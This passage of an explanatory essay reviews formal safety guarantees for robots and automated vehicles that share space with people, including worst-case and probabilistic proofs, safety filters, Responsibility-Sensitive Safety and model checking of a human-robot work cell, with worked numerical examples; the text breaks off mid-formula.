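# Formal Safety Guarantees and Models of Human Behaviour in Autonomous Agents That Work Alongside People

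## Why guarantees and models of people pull apart

A formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that a machine will not cause a specified kind of harm, or will cause it only with a probability below a stated limit. Aircraft control systems already have to meet such requirements. The proofs become harder to write, and much harder to rely on, when the machine works among people, because whether harm occurs then depends partly on what those people do. No model predicts a pedestrian's behaviour as accurately as equations predict an electric motor's.

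Engineers could ignore this tension while robots stayed in warehouses and factories. Knödler's 2025 dissertation at Delft University of Technology, *Safe and Interaction-Aware Local Motion Planning in Human-Centered Environments*, describes mobile robots moving into hospitals, restaurants, streets and homes. She notes that most of them still deal with people by stopping or slowly getting out of the way.

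Suppose one of these robots is carrying medication along a hospital corridor at 1 metre per second, and a person is walking towards it. There is room to pass if each keeps to one side. The robot can measure the person's position and speed, but not whether they will keep right, stop to read a message, or turn into a doorway on the robot's side. Two people would settle this with a glance and a half-step. The guarantees the robot's designer can give about the encounter depend on how much the designer is willing to assume about the person.

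### What a guarantee promises

A guarantee for this robot is conditional. If the robot accelerates and brakes as its model describes, its sensors report the person's position within a stated error, and the person moves within stated limits, then no collision occurs, or a collision has at most a stated probability. If any of these conditions fails, the proof no longer supports any conclusion. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of methods for keeping autonomous systems safe, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) complain that critics misread such results as claims to "absolute safety". They describe a guarantee as specifying the conditions under which a particular system will avoid a specified class of catastrophic failure. These operating conditions, which the car industry calls the "operational design domain", include the behaviour of people nearby as well as the terrain and the weather.

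The person enters the proof in a quite concrete way. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, used a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a mathematical argument, to establish several safety properties for a wheeled robot. They assume very little about moving obstacles, and a walking person counts as one. The obstacle may head in any direction and change course at will, provided that its speed never exceeds a known maximum V. On that assumption they prove "passive safety", which means that the robot is never itself moving when a collision happens. In the simplest version of the proof, a robot with speed v, braking power b, maximum acceleration A and a reaction time of at most ε has to brake unless its distance from the obstacle is greater than

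v²/(2b) + V·v/b + (A/b + 1)·(A·ε²/2 + ε·(v + V)).

The first term is the robot's stopping distance. The second is the distance the person could cover while the robot brakes, if they head straight for it. The rest allows for the reaction time, during which the robot may still be speeding up and the person may still be approaching.

The clearance the corridor robot needs depends heavily on V. Suppose, for illustration, that it can brake and accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and react within a tenth of a second. At its speed of 1 metre per second, it needs 0.7 metres of clearance from an object that never moves, 2.5 metres from someone who may walk at 1.5 metres per second, and 4.3 metres from someone who may run at 3. The proof measures distance as the larger of the gaps along and across the corridor, so only the gap across counts at the moment of passing, and few corridors leave 2.5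 metres between a robot and a person. With 1 metre between them, the robot has to slow to under 0.4 metres per second before it may do anything but brake, even if the person is plainly going to walk straight past.

The designer could set V lower, but hospital staff do sometimes run. Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their result holds "as long as the robot fits to the model", and a proof cannot show whether the model is realistic. Stronger guarantees need further assumptions. A passively safe robot may stop right in front of someone who has no time to avoid it, so Mitsch and colleagues also prove a "passive friendly" property, under which the robot leaves others enough room to stop. The proof assumes a minimum braking ability and a maximum reaction time for whoever is approaching.

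### Filters, safe sets and the cost of caution

Designers often keep the safety argument separate from the software that plans deliveries. They add a *safety filter*, a runtime component that checks each action the machine proposes and changes or replaces any that could lead to harm. Hsu and colleagues consider this separation the main advantage, because the planner can carry out its task without accounting for safety, and engineers can design the filter without knowing the task.

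The filter works with a *safe set*, which is the set of situations from which the machine can still avoid harm, given the assumptions about people. This is smaller than the set of situations in which no harm has occurred yet. A robot travelling at full speed half a metre from an oncoming person has not hit anybody, but it is outside the safe set because it can no longer stop in time.

The boundary of the safe set depends on the *human model*, a mathematical description of what a person may do or is likely to do next. A crude human model might allow any motion at up to 1.5 metres per second. Another might be a neural network that assigns probabilities to the paths a pedestrian could take over the next few seconds. The more behaviour a worst-case model allows, the smaller the safe set becomes and the more often the filter intervenes. *Conservatism* is the loss of speed, progress or permitted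 actions when the machine guards against behaviour that rarely or never occurs. In the extreme case, the robot never moves, so it causes no collisions but is useless. Hsu and colleagues recall prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe gap on a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

Underestimating what may happen is worse than overestimating it. Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, describe this dilemma for an underwater vehicle in currents of uncertain strength. If the designer overestimates the currents, there may be no feasible plan; an underestimate might lead to catastrophic failure. They therefore compute the largest disturbance under which the vehicle can still complete its task, so that an operator can decide whether to launch it in that day's sea conditions. One could do the same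 for the corridor and compute the fastest person the robot can handle when travelling at a given speed. The analogy is limited because people, unlike currents, may slow down when they notice the robot and may get used to it over several months.

### Worst-case and probabilistic guarantees

A worst-case guarantee means that the system never enters a set of failure situations, F, whatever sequence of actions the person takes from a bounded set, D. At its widest, D contains every physically possible action, including the most dangerous one, which is what *worst-case assumption* means when applied to people. A probabilistic guarantee replaces the set of actions with a probability distribution over behaviour, and means that the system stays out of F with probability at least 1 − δ. Hsu and colleagues point out that the two guarantees coincide when δ is zero and the distribution covers all of D.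 For any larger δ, a catastrophic failure can happen even if every modelling assumption is true.

Probabilistic guarantees also differ in the period they cover. Some methods bound the chance of failure over the whole run, others over a fixed horizon or at each time step separately. A low per-step bound can still allow a much higher chance of failure over many steps. For example, if a robot makes ten decisions a second with a bound of 0.1% per step, and failures are independent and occur at the permitted rate, the chance of at least one failure during a twenty-second encounter is about 18%.

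The appropriate kind of guarantee seems to depend on the stakes. Hsu and colleagues accept probabilistic guarantees for a robot vacuum cleaner, which may bump into things now and then, but are wary of them for cars, because dangerous events are rare and a statistical assessment can easily miss them. Hu (2025), one of the three, asks in *From Gambits to Assurances* whether it is enough for an autonomous vehicle to avoid a fallen cyclist 99.9% of the time, and what we should think if it reaches that rate only by always stopping and waiting for the person to move. He argues for adding worst-case assurances to the statistical ones, within a vetted set of operating conditions.

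A worst-case guarantee also depends on an empirical prediction about people, unless D, the set of human behaviours it covers, includes everything physically possible. Setting a top walking speed of 1.5 metres per second, for example, assumes that nobody will run. A probabilistic guarantee at least estimates the chance of failure, but the estimate is only as good as the distribution behind it, and data are scarcest for the unusual behaviour that does the most damage.

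### Two traditions

Research on these questions comes from two communities that have mostly worked apart. The formal one grew out of program verification and control theory. Tumova and colleagues find that many formal approaches treat people as one more source of uncertainty in the environment, to which the robot reacts. Others model the person as an adversary, a collaborator or an agent with uncertain behaviour, and some have no explicit model of the person and rely on feedback instead. Work on safety mostly uses the pessimistic treatments. Hsu and colleagues describe the underlying analysis as a pursuit game in which the robot tries to avoid failure and the pursuer tries to cause it. This analysis treats the person in the corridor as the pursuer, even though they only want to get to the ward.

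The pessimism is justified because a proof that assumes little about people holds for nearly all of them, including children and people looking at their phones. But if people can move that freely, they can also keep the robot from ever arriving. In an example from Mitsch and colleagues, an obstacle blocks the robot's path, waits for it to choose another, and then moves over to block that one too. A limit on other people's speed was enough to prove safety, but proving that the robot could get across an intersection required something closer to cooperation. For that proof, they had to restrict the analysis to obstacles that "behave reasonably", which in this case means crossing traffic that never drops below a minimum speed.

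Research on socially aware coordination starts from cooperation between robots and people. Knödler lists what people expect of a robot in a building: it should walk on the right in a corridor where that is the custom, keep a comfortable distance, give way, and not drive between two people who are talking. No rulebook defines these norms, so researchers often have the robot learn them from human demonstrations. They also consider how people respond to the robot, since a person may act differently depending on whether it yields. The usual planner ignores this. It predicts where the person will go and then finds a path around the prediction, which tends to make it overly defensive and difficult for people to read. Knödler instead gives the planner a simple model of how pedestrians react to each of its possible moves. In her simulations the robot can then guide nearby people, and she warns that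 the designer has to prevent it from exploiting their willingness to step aside.

The corridor robot would do much better under this approach. It could drift early to its right, the person would see this and move to their own right, and neither would have to stop. But the approach generally lacks a proof of safety. Knödler notes that policies learned from demonstrations carry no formal safety guarantee. If a robot keeps its speed because its model predicts that the person will move over, safety depends partly on the cooperation of someone who may not have seen the robot.

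Attempts to combine formal guarantees with models of people are recent. Knödler proposes putting a safety filter around a socially trained policy. Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, instead use a statistical technique to set the filter's safety margins according to how wrong its predictions tend to be. They report fewer collisions than baseline methods in their navigation experiments, but their formal guarantee is only probabilistic, since it bounds the probability that the robot respects its safety constraints.

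### Writing the assumptions down

*Formalizing and Guaranteeing Human-Robot Interaction* (Kress-Gazit, Eder and colleagues, 2020), a position paper by fifteen researchers in robotics and verification, argues for using formal methods around people but holds that it is unrealistic to verify a complete human-robot system. Physical systems are uncertain, people differ from one another, and the interaction between the two adds further difficulties. There is no "typical" human in the way there is a typical robot of a given make. People also grow less cautious around machines they know, cutting corners and passing closer to obstacles. A nurse who has passed the delivery robot several hundred times will probably walk closer to it than she did in the first week, so a model that described her well when the hospital bought the robot may be wrong by the end of the year.

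On this view, formal work is useful because it forces designers to state their assumptions about what the robot, the person and the surroundings may do. Verification engineers call this pattern assume-guarantee reasoning. They check the system only for inputs that satisfy a written specification, and claim nothing about other inputs. Here the inputs come from the person. The written specification shows where the guarantee stops, so engineers can plan for the machine to degrade gracefully beyond that point.

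Stating an assumption does not make it true, but it does let somebody check it. The corridor robot can use its sensors to monitor whether anyone is moving faster than 1.5 metres per second, and switch to a more cautious mode when someone is, but it cannot check whether people are "behaving normally" until a designer has defined what that means. Kress-Gazit and colleagues offer research directions here rather than results, and they expect that no single technique will be enough. Methods that examine every possible behaviour need coarse simplifications of the world, while testing can handle realistic detail but cannot provide a proof, so in practice a project has to combine them.

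Designers therefore start by stating the guarantee and every assumption about people it depends on, and checking whether the task can tolerate ordinary human error. They then build the filter that enforces safety at runtime. Since a filter based on the broadest assumptions tends to stop the machine too often, they narrow those assumptions while monitoring whether the person still fits them, put error bounds on learned predictions, and account for people responding to the machine. Robot arms that may touch people need limits on contact as well as distance. Designers also have to choose fallback actions that keep the machine useful and considerate when the filter intervenes, and work out how much of the approach applies to software agents, which share tasks with people but not physical space. Finally, they use tests with people and records from service to check how far the assumptions were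 true.

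## Stating the guarantee and what it assumes of people

Nobody can prove that a car "drives safely", because the phrase does not define what counts as harm or what other road users may do. A provable claim has to be more specific. For a car following another, it might be that on a straight single-lane road where nobody reverses, the rear car never runs into the front car, provided that its sensors and brakes work, that it responds within half a second, and that the front car never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared (m/s²). Much of the research on wording such claims concerns road traffic, where strangers meet at high speed and the law already assigns part of the duty to avoid accidents.

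This claim covers only rear-end collisions, so a rear car that frightens the driver ahead into swerving off the road has not violated it. *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding* (Inala, Ma and colleagues, 2021) uses a similarly simple definition in its simulations, where the robot and the person are each represented by a rectangle and safety means that the rectangles never overlap.

The condition about sensors and brakes excludes failures of functional safety. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) distinguishes functional safety, which concerns hardware faults and software bugs, from nominal safety, which concerns whether the car's decisions are safe when everything works as designed. A car can meet ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety, and still crash because its decision logic is bad. Assumptions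 about other people belong to nominal safety.

A claim also needs a time horizon. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) reports that the methods it reviewed could guarantee that a vehicle would not cause a collision within the next one or two seconds. Such a guarantee is not much use if the vehicle then cannot avoid a crash in the third second. *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* (Pek and Althoff) removes the limit by defining safety recursively. A state counts as safe if the car has a collision-free path from it to another safe state, such as standing still in a place where it may stop.

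A guarantee may also include a probability. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think society will want the death rate to fall to one per billion hours of driving, a thousandth of the human rate. They argue that test driving cannot establish this. By their bound, a system that has an accident once in N hours on average has at least a 13% chance of completing N test hours without one, so a clean record of that length hardly distinguishes it from a system that never crashes. A billion hours is about thirty billion miles. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, calculate that a thousand employees driving day and night would need 114 years to complete it, and any change to the planning software would restart the count. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore split the claim in two. Their driving rules guarantee, with no probability attached, that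 the car causes no accident if the assumptions hold. The probability applies to sensing errors, which they expect to bound offline with about 100,000 hours of recorded driving.

The word "causes" in that claim brings up the question of who has to avoid the accident.

### Why nobody can promise to avoid every collision

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call an action absolutely safe if no accident can follow it at any later time. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other vehicles ahead, behind and on both sides, has no such action available, because it has nowhere to go if they close in. It could avoid this position only by never using a highway with more than two lanes, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say amounts to not driving at all.

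Human drivers have the same problem. Tort law, the law on compensation for harm, deals with it through the duty of care, which requires reasonable care from anyone whose acts could harm others. A driver who allowed for the worst that every other road user might do could not drive at all, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about the worst case instead. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye expressed one set of these assumptions mathematically and named it Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS).

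They wanted an interpretation of the duty of care that people would recognise, that engineers could verify, and that would still let the car make progress. Under one interpretation they describe, which fails the last requirement, a car would change lanes only if nobody else had to adjust their speed. Such a car would be careful, but in most societies it would block traffic.

### The five rules and the following distance

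RSS rests on five informal rules, which in paraphrase are:

1. Do not run into the car in front.
2. Do not cut in recklessly.
3. Wait for others to give you the right of way, and never seize it.
4. Take care wherever you cannot see far.
5. Prevent any accident you can, unless doing so would cause another.

The mathematics turns each rule into conditions that a car can check from current positions and speeds. The rule about the car in front shows how this works. Take a rear car travelling at speed v and a front car at speed u, and suppose that both do the worst the model allows. The front car brakes at its maximum rate B and stops after u²/(2B). The rear car needs a response time ρ before it brakes, and at worst it is accelerating at a rate a throughout. During that time it covers v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 and reaches a speed of v + a·ρ. It then brakes at a rate b, which takes another (v + a·ρ)²/(2b).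 The gap has to cover the difference between the two cars' travel:

d = v·ρ + a·ρ²/2 + (v + a·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative.

Comparing only the stopping points is enough because the model assumes b is smaller than B. If the two cars ever have the same speed, the front car slows more quickly from then on, and the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end. Hasuo (2022) stresses that this condition is crucial in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, an introduction to the logic behind the model. If the rear car braked harder than the front car, the gap could be smallest while both were still moving, and the formula would not account for this.

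Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and the rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 10.4 m while responding, reaches 21.5 m/s, and needs another 57.8 m to stop, so it travels 68.2 m in all. If the front car can brake at 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, and the safe distance is about 43.2 m. If it can brake at only 6 m/s², it stops after 33.3 m, and the safe distance is about 34.8 m. Assuming gentler braking by the driver ahead therefore shortens the safe distance by more than eight metres.

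The corridor proof of Mitsch and colleagues increases the clearance by the distance a person might cover towards the robot. The model here reduces the clearance by the front car's stopping distance, because it assumes that the car keeps moving forward as it brakes.

Three of the parameters describe the rear car. The response time ρ is the longest delay before it brakes, a is its maximum acceleration during that delay, and b is the minimum braking it must then apply. Hasuo treats b as comfortable rather than emergency braking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect an automated car to have a shorter response time and a higher b than a human driver, and they would adjust the values for wet or icy roads.

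The proof assumes that the driver ahead will not brake harder than B. If that person does, the proof fails, and the rear car has no way to determine how good the front car's brakes are. A very large B would make the assumption nearly always true. But with B infinite, the rear car in the example has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still and keep 68.2 m behind it, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values, since these define what each driver, human or automated, may assume about the others.

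Different assumptions can produce nearly the same distance, so the distance alone is not enough to identify them. Hasuo gives example values of 0.3 s for the response time, 2 m/s² for acceleration, and 4 and 8 m/s² for braking. At 20 m/s these give a distance of about 34.1 m, close to the 34.8 m above. With Hasuo's values the distance is this short because the machine responds faster, whereas with the earlier values it is this short because the driver in front is assumed not to brake hard.

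### From one distance to a whole journey

A safe distance at one moment does not guarantee safety later, so RSS adds a "proper response", which is what a car must do when the distance becomes unsafe. The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time. After that it must brake at *b* or harder until the distance is safe again or it has stopped, and it may not set off while the situation is still dangerous. The proof is by induction. No collision can happen while the distance is safe, and the formula ensures that none happens during a proper response. Each dangerous period therefore ends with the car at a safe distance or at a standstill, and the same argument applies from there.

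In the model, the safe sideways distance between two cars leaves some space between them even if both accelerate towards each other during the response time and then brake sideways. Two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways, so the required response depends on which of the two distances became unsafe last. A car that has been alongside another and drifts towards it must stop drifting. Cars approaching head-on must both brake. Two such cars, each travelling at 20 m/s, need about 136 m between them if both use the values above and brake at 4 m/s².

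The rules apply to one pair of cars at a time. A car works out the limit that each neighbour places on its acceleration and obeys the strictest. This keeps the computation small, but the rules must be chosen carefully so that they don't conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, the car might have to accelerate for the vehicle behind and brake for the one in front.

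Hasuo reads RSS as a two-sided contract. The proof that a car avoids collisions assumes that other drivers follow the five rules, and a second argument has to show that the car follows them too, so that others can rely on it. He calls the second argument for the following-distance rule informal, because the five rules are not mathematical statements.

Roohi and colleagues found further gaps when they restated the basic model in formal notation. The original proofs are by hand, and some are only sketches. The original distance formula assumes that each car has exact, up-to-the-moment data on the other's speed, but real sensors report with a delay. Of the nine automatic verification tools they listed, none could express the problem. They also point out that under any blame-based model, every accident must have at least one party at fault, because otherwise the rules could clear every driver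 of blame without preventing any crashes.

### Assuming that people obey the law

A designer can also take the limits on behaviour from traffic law. Set-based prediction computes the whole region that another road user could occupy at each future moment, whereas an ordinary prediction gives one likely path. Pek and Althoff include all physically feasible motions that traffic rules allow. Naumann and colleagues describe the principle as excluding behaviour that would make the other party solely responsible for a resulting accident.

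Such regions grow quickly. After a few seconds, a car ahead could be almost anywhere it may lawfully drive, and a method that required staying clear of all those places would reject most plans. Pek and Althoff let an ordinary planner propose a comfortable path based on what others will most likely do. Their method finds the last point on this path from which the car could still escape, whatever the others lawfully did, and adds an emergency manoeuvre there that ends in a safe state. The car may follow the path only once the stretch up to that point and the manoeuvre both pass the check. If the others then do something unlikely but lawful, the car carries out the emergency manoeuvre.

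Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that an autonomous vehicle never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. In tests on critical urban situations recorded in real traffic, the vehicle carried out only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users. Pek's dissertation, *Provably Safe Motion Planning for Autonomous Vehicles Through Online Verification* (2020), reports more than a hundred tests with a BMW 7-series car and finds no overly conservative behaviour in recorded urban traffic.

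These tests show that the method can verify plans quickly enough for a real car and does what the mathematics predicts, but they are weaker evidence about people. The driving experiments used a static obstacle and simulated vehicles and pedestrians. Scimex's *Could a new algorithm make self-driving cars accident-proof?* reports that the researchers in the 2020 study replayed recorded incidents to the algorithm and acknowledge that it works only if human drivers drive legally. People in a replay also follow their recorded paths whatever the automated car does.

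Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other road users follow common-sense rules, which may not be true. Their own guarantee has much the same weakness because it assumes lawful behaviour, while some drivers speed and some pedestrians cross against the lights. They partly address this by adjusting the prediction when a road user breaks the law. This helps once the violation is visible, but less when the violation is itself a sudden step into the road. One advantage of lawful-behaviour prediction over RSS is that its limits come from published rules, which both lawyers and engineers can read. The method is still in use in *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a large language model makes driving decisions. *SanDRA* uses other vehicles' most likely paths to check for traffic violations and set-based predictions to rule out collisions.

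### Assuming that people will brake when they must

Inala and colleagues instead assume that a person will take some evasive action when safety requires it, but may do almost anything in ordinary circumstances. The designer specifies a backup action for the robot, such as gradual braking, and a set of backup actions for the person, such as braking by at least a given amount while steering within some range.

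The model assumes that people always act to avoid a collision if they can. It also assumes that they allow for the robot taking its backup action, so its braking does not surprise them. If no action of theirs would guarantee safety, they are assumed to take one from their own backup set. Inala and colleagues call the resulting property "safety modulo fault". Designers who are unsure of the details should err towards assuming that people anticipate fewer robot actions than they really do, and towards making the human backup set wider than necessary.

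The safety filter, which Inala and colleagues call a shield, computes every state the robot and the person could reach if the robot took its proposed action and then braked while the person did anything in the backup set. If none of these states is a collision and both end at rest, the robot takes the action. Otherwise it brakes. At a crossroads, this lets the robot go first when an approaching driver would need to slow only slightly, and makes it wait when slowing slightly would not prevent a collision.

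This requires more of people than RSS does in the following-distance example, where the driver in front only has to avoid braking too hard or reversing. At the crossroads, the driver has to notice the robot and slow down. The check also assumes that the person brakes from the first time step, with no reaction time. A designer could add a delay, since the method allows sets that vary over time.

Inala and colleagues tested the filter in simulated merging, crossing and left-turn tasks, attaching it to an aggressive controller that drives straight for its goal and ignores people. In the backup set, the person brakes at least half as hard as the robot and steers by up to 18 degrees either way. The researchers compared the filtered robot with the aggressive controller alone and with a more careful planner that predicts people will keep their current velocity. Across 100 simulations with simulated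 humans, the filtered robot was always safe. The careful planner had some collisions and took considerably longer to reach its goal.

Then 18 real people controlled the other vehicle from a keyboard. Their instructions were to put safety first but drive aggressively and try to arrive before the robot. The filtered robot was again much faster than the careful planner, but this time it was somewhat less safe. Inala and colleagues claim safety with real humans in their heading for this result, but the result does not support that claim. The theorem may well be correct. A simulator has no worn brakes or dirty sensors, so the most likely explanation is that some users did not behave as the proof assumed. Collisions in a keyboard game hurt nobody, so players may take risks they would avoid in a car.

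The settings probably contributed too. Inala and colleagues had made the filter as aggressive as they could while keeping it safe with the simulated humans, and they suggest using more conservative values and tuning them to data from real drivers. More generally, a designer who adjusts an assumption until the simulation produces no accidents is fitting it to simulated humans, and it may not hold for real ones.

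### "Reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, measured

All these methods need numerical assumptions about what people do. In 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846, a standard on the assumptions that safety models for automated driving should make. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal, 2023) describes the standard as a minimum set of assumptions for given traffic situations, expressed as bounds on speed, acceleration, braking, heading and similar quantities. A bound matters only if exceeding it could bring the other road user closer to the car. When the car is following another, for instance, the only relevant bound is how hard the one in front may brake, which RSS calls maximum braking.

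The bounds are meant to cover "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, which Certad and colleagues take to mean behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence". This definition excludes Hasuo's hypothetical comet that stops the front car instantly. It does not specify how rare an act must be before a designer may ignore it, and the car's safety depends on where the designer sets that threshold.

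Certad and colleagues knew of no earlier attempt to extract such bounds from real traffic. They used the UniD dataset, filmed by drone over a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. It covers almost three hours of weekday traffic, with 1,124 vehicles and 7,101 pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. A program treated each car in turn as the automated one, searched for four situations from the standard, and recorded how the other road users moved. The largest value in each category became the bound.

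| Situation | Other road user | Cases | Largest recorded value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead of the car | Vehicle | 328 | Braking at 2.01 m/s² |
| Ahead of the car | Cyclist | 132 | Braking at 2.46 m/s² |
| Behind the car | Vehicle | 352 | Accelerating at 2.66 m/s² |
| Beside the car | Pedestrian | 4,416 | Sideways speed of 0.22 m/s |
| Beside the car | Vehicle | 2,832 | Sideways speed of 0.31 m/s |
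| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Pedestrian | 1,464 | Longitudinal speed of 8.24 m/s |
| Crossing away from a crosswalk | Cyclist | 173 | Longitudinal speed of 13.13 m/s |

Some of these figures are sensitive to a few observations. A pedestrian moving at 8.24 m/s, or almost 30 km/h, is sprinting, so a single runner or tracking error could have set the bound for everyone. Only three cases had a pedestrian walking ahead of the car in the same direction, and Certad and colleagues warn that the bound from those cases may not be representative.

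The bounds are the largest values in the data, so the study gives no evidence of how often people would exceed them on another day. If the next encounter is like the earlier ones and independent of them, the chance that it exceeds the largest of n recorded values is 1/(n + 1). For braking by a vehicle ahead, with 328 cases, this gives a rough estimate of 0.3%. An automated car that followed other vehicles thirty times a day would then meet harder braking than the bound about once every eleven days. The real rate could be higher, since the same driver may appear in several cases and the recordings come from one quiet campus.

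The braking figure also shows why using a measured maximum in a proof can be unsafe. Ordinary cars can brake several times harder than 2.01 m/s², and drivers do so when a child runs out, but nobody had to during those three hours. With 2.01 m/s² in the RSS formula at the campus speed limit, and the other values as before, the safe distance is zero. The formula no longer applies, because the rear car now brakes harder than the front one, and a correct calculation gives about two metres. At 50 km/h, two metres would leave no chance of stopping in time if the driver ahead made a real emergency stop. Recordings of ordinary driving are better at showing that a proposed bound is too low than at showing that it is high enough.

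### Blame and injury

The main objection to guarantees that depend on who is at fault is that a car can meet them and still be in many accidents, such as hitting a pedestrian who stepped out in the wrong place. Some of the literature is open to this objection because it presents protection from liability as a benefit of the guarantee. Hasuo writes that a vehicle is not responsible for an accident as long as it respects the five rules, and he presents this as an answer to manufacturers' worries about liability. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022), a review, describes work claiming that a vehicle bears no liability if engineers have verified its path against fully law-abiding traffic. Pek and Althoff consider it an advantage of their method that, after a collision, one can show that somebody else broke the rules.

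The choice of numbers can also change who is responsible for a crash. In the earlier example of two cars at 20 m/s, if a regulator has set maximum braking at 6 m/s², the rear car keeps the required 34.8 m. The driver in front sees a child and brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car then brakes at only 4 m/s², the minimum in its proper response, it hits the front car at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. Under the definitions in RSS, the driver in front is responsible because they braked harder than the 6 m/s² maximum.

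Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this with their fifth rule. When another road user fails to respond properly and a collision is coming, the car must look for an evasive manoeuvre, assuming the other will carry on as they are, and take it if it endangers nobody else. In the example, the rear car would avoid the crash by braking at 4.7 m/s², well within the model's limits. A car that stuck to its minimum braking and hit the front car would therefore have broken the rules, and its manufacturer could not blame only the driver ahead.

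The reply works for mistakes that the car can still correct, including large ones such as the emergency stop above, which breaks the model's assumption by a third. But the fifth rule applies only where an escape exists. It does not require the car to have left more room beforehand, and no theorem bounds the number of people hurt when there is no escape. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would answer that a rule requiring cars to prevent every accident would keep them at extremely low speeds. That is a fair defence of having some limit, but it does not show that a particular limit is right.

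Inala and colleagues use "fault" more carefully, to mean only that a person acted outside the model, without implying who is to blame. The designer remains responsible for choosing assumptions that reasonable people satisfy. This seems the better way to read all the guarantees above. The law on fault is a sensible source of assumptions, because people know the rules and mostly follow them. A designer might also learn from data how road users share the effort of avoiding one another. But the law on fault is a poor measure of harm. Measuring harm requires counting everyone injured, whoever was to blame, and crash records from fleets in service can supply that count.

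It is easy to write a plan for the following car if the driver ahead brakes harder than 6 m/s². The car should brake as hard as necessary, up to the limit of its tyres, unless that endangers someone else. A robot arm that keeps a separation distance based on how fast a worker might approach needs a separate plan for a worker who approaches faster than assumed.

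## Checking the task design against human error

In each cycle, a worker should place a part in a fixture, step back and press a start button, after which a robot arm reaches in to machine the part. A scanner monitors the area around the fixture and keeps the arm still while anyone is inside. The danger comes mostly from doing the steps in the wrong order, so limits on walking speed are not enough to establish whether the task is safe. For example, the worker might press the button while still leaning in to straighten a part. Engineers can look for such sequences before building anything by checking a model of the task.

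### Searching every order of events

The first step is to describe the worker, the arm and the scanner as separate state machines. A state machine lists the conditions something can be in and the events that move it from one to another. The worker is inside or outside, the arm is still or moving, and the scanner reads "clear" or "occupied". The machines communicate through shared events, such as the button press. Together they have at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 states.

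The engineers then write the requirement in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The operator G means "at every moment from now on", so the requirement for this cell is

G ¬(moving ∧ inside),

or in words, the arm never moves while the worker is inside. An arm that never moved at all would satisfy this, so engineers usually add a second requirement, that every loaded part eventually gets machined.

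A model checker is a program that explores every combined state the machines can reach. It either confirms the requirement or returns a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that violates it. If the modelled worker always follows the plan, the checker finds no counterexample. It also finds none if the worker may press the button too early, because the scanner stops the arm. If the scanner may also miss somebody, the checker finds a counterexample in which the worker presses the button and stays inside, the scanner reads "clear", and the arm moves.

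That sequence is easy to spot by hand, but people overlook such combinations in larger tasks. *Modeling Operator Behavior in the Safety Analysis of Collaborative Robotic Applications* added operator errors to an existing safety analysis for robots that share work with people and found hazardous situations that nobody had recognised.

The computation needed for exhaustive search grows quickly. Ten machines with ten states each have up to ten billion combined states. Like any proof, the result also depends on the model, which may leave out acts such as climbing over the fixture.

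### From whether to how often

No scanner is perfect, so a model that allows for missed detections will usually have a counterexample somewhere. The engineer then needs to know how likely it is. A Markov decision process is a state machine in which somebody makes a choice in each state, and chance then determines the next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the choice. Here the worker chooses whether to stay inside, and chance determines whether the scanner misses them. The highest probability of harm within n more steps, starting from state s, is

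pₙ(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · pₙ₋₁(s′),

where a is a choice, the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of each. The value is 1 in any state where harm has occurred, and p₀ is 0 in all the others. A model checker computes the values step by step from there. Kress-Gazit and colleagues mention an assisted-living scenario that researchers modelled in this way for PRISM, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

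The maximum in the formula is a worst-case assumption about the worker. Suppose the scanner misses 1% of the cases in which the worker stays inside, and the cell runs 500 cycles a day. A worker who stayed inside every time would have a 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ chance of at least one unprotected exposure that day, which is about 99%. Real workers do not behave like that. If the worker stays inside in 2% of cycles, the chance per cycle is 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, and over 500 independent cycles it is

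1 − (1 − 0.0002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

If fatigue raises the 2% to 5%, the result is about 22%. An exposure may not cause an injury, since the arm may be at the far end of its reach. But even at 2%, an exposure would occur about once every ten working days, which few factories would accept.

Larger models, especially those with continuous movement, are often impossible to search completely. Statistical model checking instead simulates many random runs and counts how many satisfy the requirement. If k out of n runs do, then

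Pr(F≤τ success) ≈ k/n,

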